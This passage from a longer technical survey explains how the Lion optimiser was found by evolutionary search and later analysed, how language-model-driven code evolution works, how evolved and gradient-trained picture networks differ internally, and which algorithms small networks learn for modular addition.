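The best-known product of this line of work is Lion, an optimiser, which is a rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it with a search that started from AdamW, the usual choice for large models (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It also pulls every weight slightly towards zero (*weight decay*).

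Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one statement, using 45 mathematical functions. The population held 1,000 programs, each scored by how well it trained a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to run only about a tenth of them, because the rest duplicated earlier ones. Here the hash recorded how a program computes its outputs from its inputs, and the search could calculate it without running the program. Comparing these hashes is closer to comparing strategies than comparing predictions is, though two formulas that are algebraically equal but computed differently may still count as different.

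By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. The researchers allowed such statements because each mutation can change only one statement, so a larger change may need statements with no effect as intermediate steps. Unused gates played the same role in the logic circuits described earlier.

In many runs, fitness on small models kept rising while performance on larger test tasks fell. The researchers therefore retested promising programs on tasks about 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and dropped those that no longer beat the baseline.

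### From the winning program to Lion

A program automatically removed the redundant statements from the winner, and the researchers edited what was left by hand:

| In the winning program | Researchers' edit | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| m divided by the square root of m² | Replace with the sign of m | Mathematically equal |
| A hyperbolic cosine stored in m | Delete | The next step overwrites m before using it |
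| Clipping and an arcsine applied to the gradient | Delete | Results were no worse without them |
| Two averaging steps, with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | Replace with one average, with constant 0.99 | Approximately equal |

Only the first two edits leave the program's results unchanged. The fourth edit is a looser approximation than it looks. If v is the stored average and g the new gradient, the program's first step computes m = 0.101g + 0.899v. Its second step replaces v with −0.109g + 1.109m, which is about 0.003g + 0.997v. An average with constant 0.997 covers roughly the last 330 steps, while one with constant 0.99 covers about the last 100. Lion is therefore a simplified variant of the winning program, and the evidence for it comes from the tests that followed.

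For each weight w, with gradient g and stored average m, Lion does the following:

1. Compute c = 0.9m + 0.1g.
2. Replace w with w − η(sign(c) + λw), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay.
3. Replace m with 0.99m + 0.01g.

Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount η at every step, and the gradients determine only the direction. The two constants give the latest gradient extra influence without shortening the span of past gradients that m averages. Suppose m is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3. Then c is −0.012, so the weight moves in the direction the new gradient alone would give, but m falls only to 0.0168 and stays positive. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one number per weight instead of two.

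Xiangning Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of one image classifier from 75.48% to 77.44% and matched or beat Adam-type optimisers on language tasks, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Google also used it in a production system for search advertising. Chen and colleagues' intuition was that Lion improves accuracy because taking signs adds noise, which may help a model generalise. In support, they noted that the classifier trained with Lion had a higher error on its training images but did better on new ones.

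### Why three lines needed a theory

An optimiser designed from a theory usually comes with some account of the problem it solves, but Lion came with successful test results instead. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin (a different Chen from the one who led the Lion paper) pointed out that nobody knew whether Lion's combination of parts would reliably converge, or to what. They proved that Lion with weight decay λ minimises the loss subject to the constraint that every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ.

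The limit follows from the second line of the rule. Each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ) and then adds or subtracts at most η. So the new |w| is at most (1 − ηλ)|w| + η. Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

new |w| − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(|w| − 1/λ).

Any excess over 1/λ therefore shrinks by at least the factor (1 − ηλ) at every step, and a weight already within the limit stays within it. When Lizhang Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps.

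Proving that Lion then minimises the loss inside the limit is harder, because the loss may rise for a while when the stored average carries a weight past its best value. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that never increases as the system runs. For Lion this is the loss plus a positive multiple of the sum of |m| + λwm over all the weights. Inside the limit λw lies between −1 and 1, so the added terms are never negative, and they are zero when m is zero. In an idealised version of Lion with infinitely small steps, this total keeps falling until the run approaches a point where the loss has no downhill direction within the limit. The researchers found the function by working backwards from inequalities they knew to be true, "with some guesswork". They also analysed the version with finite steps.

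One of their examples has two weights and the loss (w₁ − 1.5)² + w₂². With λ = 0.5, the limit is 2, and Lion reaches the true minimum at w₁ = 1.5. An ordinary penalty on large weights would move the answer towards zero. Under Lion, the decay at 1.5 cancels three-quarters of a full push, so about seven steps in eight push w₁ up, and w₁ stays at 1.5 on average. With λ = 1.5, the limit is about 0.67, so w₁ stops there. The code contains the term λw, but no line states the limit or compares a weight with it.

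The theory also applies to Muon, a hand-designed optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once. Replacing the sign function with other functions gives a family of optimisers, each with its own constraint, and *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon belongs to this family.

But the theorem doesn't explain why Lion did well in its tests. The argument for the limit uses only the size of each push, so it would hold for any sign-based rule with the same decay, whatever averages it kept. The limit may also have little effect in practice. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that the weights never exceed three-quarters of the limit if they start small enough and the decay is weak enough for the length of the run. Lion then in effect solves the original problem without a constraint. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned Lion for language models in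 *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* and found that the best λ was about 0.6. That allows weights of up to 1.7, far larger than most weights in such models.

### Lion in later comparisons

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser separately, then tested Lion on models of 130 to 520 million parameters. Lion needed at most 5% more training data than AdamW to reach the same loss, and sometimes less, but it did relatively worse as models grew. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that Lion benefits from averaging the gradient over more examples per step, as its discoverers had reported. With enough examples per step, it could beat AdamW on a model of 124 million parameters, but it scaled poorly to 720 million.

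More recent work has not found one optimiser that is always best. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOpt*, found that rankings change with model size, the length of the text and the kind of data. Muon and its variants have been used to train large models including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, according to Bolatov, Riabinin and colleagues (2026), in *LionMuon*. Their method takes a Muon step every two or five steps and uses Lion steps, which need less computation, in between. On models of 124 and 355 million parameters, it reached a lower loss than Muon, Lion or AdamW did with the same data. Lion is a respectable optimiser that saves memory, but the large gains reported in 2023 have not held up for language models.

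Another search also found an update rule based on signs, although the rule kept some of AdamW's terms. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents this as independent support for sign-based updates. That support is weaker if the search's building blocks made a sign update easy to express, since two searches with similar building blocks may well produce similar rules.

### How much the code explains

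There is a strong case for calling evolved code transparent. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes Lion as interpretable, and the rule is only three lines long, which supports that description. People could simplify the rule, predict its memory use, combine it with Muon and prove a theorem about it without the kind of probing that failed to identify what stores elapsed time in the tone circuit.

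The opposing view is that code shows the steps but not why they work. The unexplained learning rate in AutoML-Zero is a clear example, and people could read all of Lion's code before they knew which problem it solved. In Marr's terms, having the code reveals the algorithmic level with almost no extra work but leaves part of the computational level open. With the cellular automata, by contrast, the researchers knew the task exactly and had to discover the steps.

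How much it matters that nobody can explain why an evolved program works depends on what the program is for. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a search for grids of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain forbidden patterns. Anyone can check a finished grid without understanding the program that built it. But an optimiser has to work on models that nobody has trained yet, so tests can't show in advance that it will work on them, and an explanation would help predict where it will fail.

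### Language models as the source of mutations

The search for those grids used a newer method, in which a language model proposes changes to the code. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it runs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and the language model writes a modified version. If the new program is correct and scores well enough, it joins the database. To preserve variety, the system may keep separate populations or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

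The language model's weights stay fixed, unlike in TTT-Discover, a system that adapts them to the problem. Selection still depends on the score, so why a program works is still an open question. But while Lion's search mutated one statement at a time and needed idle code to reach larger changes, a language model can rewrite a whole block in one step and draw on published techniques. It can also add helpful names and comments, but a comment about what the code does is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

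Some evolutionary searches aim to produce readable code. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that model how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The search starts from a program that gives all three moves equal probability. Each candidate program can have up to ten parameters, which gradient descent fits to the players' choices. The winning program is a proposed account of how a player decides, but it could predict the player's moves without deciding the way the player does.

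Researchers have also begun to study the searches themselves. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) classifies the edits that language models make during a search and argues that final scores don't explain how progress happens. It calls the internal dynamics of these agents "poorly understood" and reports that the agents' advantage over simpler methods, such as sampling many independent programs, depends heavily on the task, starting program, evaluator and model.

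*AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) uses persistent agents that design and run experiments as part of the search. Its developers archived their run records and audits of access to the evaluation. If such records include each intermediate program, researchers could undo individual edits in a winning program's ancestry and measure the effect, as Lenski and colleagues did for the programs that evolved EQU.

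## Evolved and gradient-trained networks that draw the same picture

Neural networks that draw pictures are easier to interpret than most, because each of their parts draws a picture too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of networks that people evolved on a website with those of networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The two kinds differed so much that Kumar and colleagues suspected a hidden flaw in gradient-trained networks generally, including large language models.

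### Networks that turn position into colour

A *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN) colours one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, plus a constant. Its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture, and each network produces only one.

Each unit between the inputs and outputs also has an activity level at every pixel. Displaying those levels as an image gives the unit's *map*, which shows everything the unit does.

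Different units apply different functions to their inputs. A sine makes stripes. The bell-shaped function 2e^(−x²) − 1 has the same value at x and −x, so the left and right halves of its map mirror each other. If later units get information about horizontal position only from symmetric units like this one, their maps are symmetric too, whatever their weights.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website first described in 2008. The site showed a user 15 pictures, each generated by a network, and the user picked one or more favourites. The site then mutated the networks behind those favourites to make the next 15 pictures. If the user had picked several, it crossed their networks before mutating them. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. Nobody set a target, so someone breeding pictures of an egg could switch to teapots if a mutant looked like one.

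Picbreeder used a version of NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a genetic algorithm that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. The genotype lists a network's units with their functions and its connections with their weights. Mutations can change a weight, add a unit or connection, or split an existing connection. The networks start small and grow over generations.

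NEAT also gives every new gene a permanent number, which crossover uses to line up genes that come from the same original mutation. A child is therefore less likely to inherit the kind of mismatched parts that could occur with the two-neuron oscillator.

### Three pictures, drawn twice

Kumar and colleagues studied evolved networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. These networks have irregular wiring, with many connections that skip layers, so the researchers first converted each one to a standard layered form without changing its computation. Extra units carry a value unchanged from layer to layer until it is needed, and any connection that the evolved network lacked gets a weight of zero.

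They then gave the same layered network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels. The resulting images looked the same as the originals. The conversion to a layered network was necessary because all three attempts to train the skull's original wiring had failed. It also put the evolved solution among those that training could in principle have reached.

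They compared the networks by looking at every unit's map and by *weight sweeps*, in which they varied one weight at a time and watched the picture change.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists to the end. Different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the maps show new patterns, and the rest repeat earlier ones. In the gradient-trained network, the maps are full of fine, irregular detail, and the two sides do not match until the output layer.

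Varying single weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while varying a weight in the gradient-trained network smeared the picture and broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the first arrangement a *unified factored representation*. It is unified because the network specifies the side of the skull once and reuses it for both left and right. It is factored because the mouth can change without changing the eyes. They call the second a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network draw the two sides, and entangled because those parts also affect features that should be independent.

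A much smaller example shows how two networks can produce identical outputs when only one of them is fractured. Suppose a network should output a brightness equal to the distance from the vertical midline, |x|. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by a weight of 1. Another adds two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), each with a weight of 1. Their outputs agree for every x. Doubling the first network's weight gives 2|x|, which is still symmetric. But doubling one of the second network's weights makes one side twice as steep as the other, because that network stores the slope in two separate weights and nothing keeps them equal.

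The results were similar for the other two pictures. The gradient-trained butterfly network drew the left and right wings separately. In the evolved apple network, separate units represented the stem, the body and the background, and one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the gradient-trained apple network, sweeps that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the gradient-trained networks were just as orderly, but with each feature spread over many units. They recombined the units of each layer into the patterns that explained most of their variation. The gradient-trained skull network's maps became slightly more orderly, but remained far less orderly than the evolved ones. Sweeping random combinations of weights revealed no hidden order either. The fracture also appeared in networks built only from max(0, x) units, the most common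 type.

All of this evidence is visual. Kumar and colleagues judged the maps by eye and chose which sweeps to print, though they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and published the complete set. They also studied only three of the thousands of pictures that Picbreeder users found. But Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune (2018) had already found that factored networks were common on the site, so the three probably aren't flukes.

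### Too many differences at once

The difference inside the networks is clear, but its cause is not, because the two methods differ in at least five ways:

| | Evolved network | Gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Random mutation and crossover | Small steps that lower the error |
| Goal | Whatever a user liked at the time | A match to the finished picture |
| Structure | Grew from a small network | Full size from the start |
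| Connections | Sparse | Every link between neighbouring layers |
| Route | Through other pictures | Directly to the target |

Kumar and colleagues think the route to the picture matters most, and they don't blame gradient descent as such. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The symmetry was an exaptation, like the checkerboard in the density rules. A network trained directly on the skull has no such earlier stage in which to acquire symmetry.

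Evolved networks also do better in weight sweeps for a reason that has little to do with how well they represent a skull. A sweep is a series of mutations, and Picbreeder users always chose among mutants. A network whose mutants still looked good gave its user more to choose from, so its line was more likely to continue. Users therefore selected indirectly for the property that sweeps measure. Gradient descent applied no comparable pressure, because the loss depended only on the picture at the current weights.

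### Changing one thing at a time

In 2011, Woolley and Stanley kept evolution and growing networks but removed the human users. Their paper, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, describes running NEAT with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Size is only an indirect sign of fracture, but the result suggests that evolving a growing network is not enough to prevent fracture.

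*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), co-written by Akarsh Kumar, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both images and text, choosing the pictures instead of human users. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the models kept returning to similar pictures and made smaller conceptual leaps than people did. But one skull they evolved changed smoothly when its network was perturbed, and was less fractured than a skull trained by gradient descent. So human users may not be essential, although one skull is weak evidence, and the models learned from human pictures and text and probably share some human tastes.

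Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, looked at the wiring instead. They kept the evolved connections in the layered version of a Picbreeder network, randomised the trainable weights and retrained the network by gradient descent. The resulting maps were partly regular, and many were symmetric. The result was fragile, and training never recovered the original solution.

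This shows that gradient descent can produce some order when the wiring is right, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of wiring from the effect of history, because people's choices had shaped the wiring. If x reaches most of the network only through a bell-shaped function, most of the maps will be symmetric whatever the weights are.

A second experiment by Do and colleagues avoids that problem because it begins with a densely connected network trained by gradient descent. They compared the maps within each layer, deleted one unit from each pair whose maps were nearly identical, retrained the network, and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining maps were clearer and more symmetric. Pruning to the same size by other methods did not have this effect. The experiment involved no evolution, human choice or roundabout route, so at least some of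 the order seen in Picbreeder can arise without them.

To quantify the comparison, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. With their pruning method, at least 5% of weights passed on every picture, while three standard pruning methods scored zero. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture and fell with more or fewer layers. But a weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass, so the score measures robustness more than factoring.

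Their theory is weaker than their experiments. Its claim that orderly solutions become a vanishing share of all solutions as networks grow is plausible. But their own table of predictions contradicts its claim that nearly every solution is orderly at the ideal width and depth. At that size, the predicted share of orderly solutions is 4.7% for a target with two basic parts and 0.26% for one with three.

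### Adding order to the loss

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) keeps gradient descent, the full network and the fixed target, and changes only what training rewards. Stanley and Joel Lehman, who co-wrote the original paper, also worked on this one. The paper first repeats the butterfly comparison, and ordinary training again produces irregular maps.

They then added a second network, which they call a *unified factored organizer* (UFO). In one version it works like this:

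1. It takes a unit's map of 65,536 values, compresses it to two numbers, and tries to rebuild the map from them.
2. The error in the rebuilt map becomes an extra term in the drawing network's loss, so training favours maps that are easy to compress. Every map is first rescaled to the same average and spread, which stops the drawing network from lowering the error just by making its activity fainter.
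3. The organizer then trains only on the quarter of each map that it rebuilt best. Otherwise it might learn to reproduce irregular maps, and the pressure to remove them would fade.

In successful runs, the butterfly's maps were more regular and more often symmetric. Success depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse.

This is good evidence that a direct route does not always lead to disorder. It is weaker evidence that the new networks are unified and factored, because the extra term rewards compressible maps and the experimenters then judged the networks by how regular the maps looked. One network they show has many units drawing nearly the same thing, which is regular but redundant. Weight sweeps would be a better test, since the extra term does not reward a network for holding up when a weight changes.

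These experiments count against the simple view that evolution produces good networks and gradient descent produces bad ones. Evolution with a fixed target produced bloated networks, while gradient descent with suitable pruning or an extra loss term produced fairly orderly ones. Open-ended search may still be the most reliable way to get orderly networks, but nobody has tested every combination on the same pictures with the same measure.

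### Do large models have the same problem?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a language model could resemble the gradient-trained skull, producing excellent answers with a patchwork of separate tricks. Their simplest example is GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

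These failures fit the hypothesis, but they have other explanations. A model could have one procedure for adding and fail to apply it to an unusual question. GPT-4 got the animals right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that broader training could hide a fracture without repairing it. If neither failure nor success is decisive, the hypothesis has to be tested on the models' internals. One could disable the parts that a model uses to add pencils and see whether it can still add chickens.

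Some evidence from inside networks supports each side. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, and a model trained on the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules. Sheppard and colleagues cite work that found smooth, orderly structures for counting, colours and days of the week inside language models, as well as Nick Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*, which suggests that networks are easier to understand than people had thought. But Sheppard and colleagues still see signs of fracture, such as an 18.3% drop in GPT-5's instruction-following when researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning.

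Sheppard and colleagues suggest that both could be true, with orderly representations for topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. That seems plausible, but so far it is a guess. Kumar and colleagues had wondered whether a network trained on many skulls would eventually unify them. In the nearest test, Do and colleagues trained a single network on three pictures, and its internal order got worse. But the pictures were of different objects, so the network had much less to share between them than it would with three skulls.

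The analogy between picture networks and language models has a more basic weakness. A picture network is trained on every pixel it will ever have to draw, so it can memorise the left and right sides separately without penalty. A language model constantly has to process sentences that were not in its training data. Shared procedures help with those, so training a language model may favour unification in a way that training a network to draw one skull does not.

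### What identical outputs leave open

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the gap as one between two criteria for equivalence. Networks can produce the same outputs but respond differently to an intervention, like the two XOR circuits, only one of which was a single mutation away from EQU.

If two networks agree on every possible input, they generalise equally well, however untidy one of them is. Networks that agree on every input compared so far can differ only on other inputs, or after something changes the networks. The skull experiment had no held-out pixels, so it doesn't measure generalisation.

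It is better evidence about later change, but mainly about change by mutation. A weight sweep moves one weight without regard to the result. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce an error, and if the new target is symmetric, it can change both halves of a fractured skull at once. A fairer test of learning would train both networks on only the left half of a skull with a wider mouth and check whether the right half of the mouth widens too. The evolved network should do better if it uses one description for both sides. Sheppard and colleagues also cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley, *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting*, on whether such networks keep old skills while learning new ones.

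Another experiment by Sheppard and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on generalisation. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In such tasks, networks often learn the training problems long before they can solve the others, a delay called *grokking*. The median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half with ordinary weight decay, but only 8,000 when the best version of the organizer was added.

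Some of that gain may have little to do with learning what regular representations look like. In another version of the method, an organizer with fixed random weights reduced the median to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for the trained one. The step counts also exclude the computation needed to run the organizer. All eight networks trained with weight decay alone eventually reached 99%, so the experiment shows only that the extra pressure makes networks generalise sooner, without showing that it improves their final accuracy.

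## Networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is addition with numbers that wrap around after p − 1, where p is the modulus. On a clock face, p is 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn the task perfectly, and researchers can check every possible input because there are so few. Researchers still disagree about whether the trained networks use one algorithm or several, much as they did about the GKL and GP rules for cellular automata.

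A network receives two numbers, a and b, scores every possible answer c, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. Training gives each symbol an *embedding*, a list of values that represents it in the rest of the network.

In many trained networks, the embeddings place the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number t sits at angle wt, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are (cos wt, sin wt). When k is 1, the numbers go round in their usual order. When k is 2, consecutive numbers are two places apart, so counting through all of them takes two laps. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies whose networks learned such circles.

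### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Like the division networks in the previous section, it showed grokking, and it solved the unseen sums only after about 10,000 passes through the data. They gave this account of the finished network:

1. The embeddings supply cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb for a few frequencies.
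2. The next two layers multiply these values and combine the products into cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and into the matching formula for sin(w(a+b)). The first of these layers is the attention layer, which carries information from the two inputs to the position where the answer appears. The second has 512 neurons that each output max(0, x).
3. The output weights combine the results with cos wc and sin wc, which gives answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). This is largest when c = a + b.
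4. The scores from the different frequencies add up.

This algorithm was later named the "clock" because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The fourth step matters because, with only one frequency, the right answer scores barely higher than the runner-up. For p = 59, the scores are 1 and 0.994. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the lead. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44 weighted equally, the right answer scores 3 and no other answer scores more than 1.94.

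The network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with that sum, the loss fell to a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

Tracking these frequencies during training showed that they built up steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still failed on new sums. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. As with EQU in Avida, most of the mechanism was in place before performance jumped.

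### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar transformer on addition modulo 59, but fixed its attention to give both inputs the same constant weight. This removed the network's most obvious way of multiplying, which requires attention that depends on the inputs, and the network averaged the two embeddings instead.

The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs that add up to 4 include 1 and 3, 0 and 4, and 6 and 10. Their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza:

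1. The embeddings place a and b on a circle, as in the clock.
2. Averaging gives the midpoint, cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. The neurons double the midpoint's angle. One way uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, so that the midpoint's horizontal distance from the centre minus its vertical distance is about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). Repeating this with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine.
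4. The output weights give answer c the score |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The third step needs only absolute values, each of which two neurons can supply, as in the brightness example in the previous section.

The extra factor in the score is a weakness because it is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. On the dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. If p = 59 and a − b = 29, the factor at k = 1 is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.03, so this circle contributes almost nothing. At k = 2 it is |cos(58π/59)|, or about 1.00. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so a pizza network needs several frequencies to cover all the pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained network's embeddings,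 its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two main tests. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a score responds in the same way to small changes in either embedding. It does if the network uses only the average of the two embeddings, but if the network multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. *Distance irrelevance* measures how independent the correct answer's score is of a − b. This measure is low for a pizza because of the extra factor.

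| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They then trained networks with blends of constant and ordinary attention. Pizzas dominated when the attention was mostly constant and clocks when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggested that extra width strengthens the layers of neurons more than it strengthens attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

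These comparisons leave out many networks. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. A network could fail their strict test for circles just because its main embedding patterns mixed two frequencies. Even so, these networks may be exceptions to any claim that all networks solve the task the same way.

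### The middle layer as numerical integration

Neither account explained how a layer of neurons that output max(0, x) produces the required cosines. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for networks with constant attention. Each neuron worked mainly at one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase.

Let t = w(a+b)/2 be the direction of the midpoint. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ outputs max(0, cos(t + φ)), and its weight on answer c is cos(wc + 2φ). The neurons at one frequency have phases spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and the area is

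∫ max(0, cos(t + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The doubled phase is what makes this work. The function max(0, cos θ) is a mixture of a constant, cos θ, cos 2θ and faster waves, and an output weight with twice the phase picks out the cos 2θ part while the rest cancels.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. They also proved an upper limit of 48% to 70% on this error without running the network on every input. Of 151 networks with different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies throughout. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

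This account also explains the results of a later experiment. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled phase in networks trained modulo 23. After training, they replaced max(0, x) with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| and x², which both produce a cos 2θ term when applied to cos θ. With x and x³, which don't produce that term, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

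The version with x² also shows how a network can partly vote for the wrong answer. Its extra factor is cos²(w(a−b)/2), and multiplying that by cos(w(a+b−c)) gives

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c)).

For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the network's scores peak at the right answer, 11, with false peaks half as high at 6 and 16. A proof by He and colleagues shows that these false peaks remain even when the network uses every frequency equally.

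The network Yip and colleagues studied had the constant attention of a pizza, but the clock formula fitted its scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which adds a multiple of −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) to the scores. Zhong and colleagues had found extra circles that contribute a term of the same form. This term is largest for pairs on opposite sides of the main circle, where a pizza's main term is smallest. If it were four-tenths as strong as the main term, the overall factor multiplying cos(w(a+b−c)) would vary between 0.4 and about 0.71 instead of between 0 and 1, so the scores would look much more like a clock's.

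A good fit to one formula is also weak evidence against the other. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of the variation in those scores.

### Cosets and approximate cosets

An early attempt at a single account, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), tried to extend the clock to all *groups*, a family of mathematical structures that includes modular addition and the reordering of lists. Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that later work on reordering lists found a different mechanism, based on cosets. They proposed that networks trained on modular addition also use an approximate form of cosets, whether they look like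 clocks or pizzas.

A coset here is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. Modulo 6, the cosets for division by 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The Chinese Remainder Theorem uses such sets to split a large problem into smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a sum modulo 91 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the first limits the sum to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the sum is 10.

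A neuron can respond to a coset directly. Suppose the modulus is 66 and a neuron follows a cosine wave of frequency 11. Since cos(2π × 11a/66) = cos(2πa/6), its response to a depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6. No frequency produces exact cosets when the modulus is a prime such as 67, but the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 still give similar values at frequency 11: 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers reached by repeated steps of the right size, here 6, an *approximate coset*.

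The same step size lets us compare neurons of different frequencies. If we list the inputs in the order 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on, instead of 0, 1, 2, 3, the neuron's 11 waves become one. After this remapping, example neurons from a clock network, a pizza network and a network without attention all traced a single wave.

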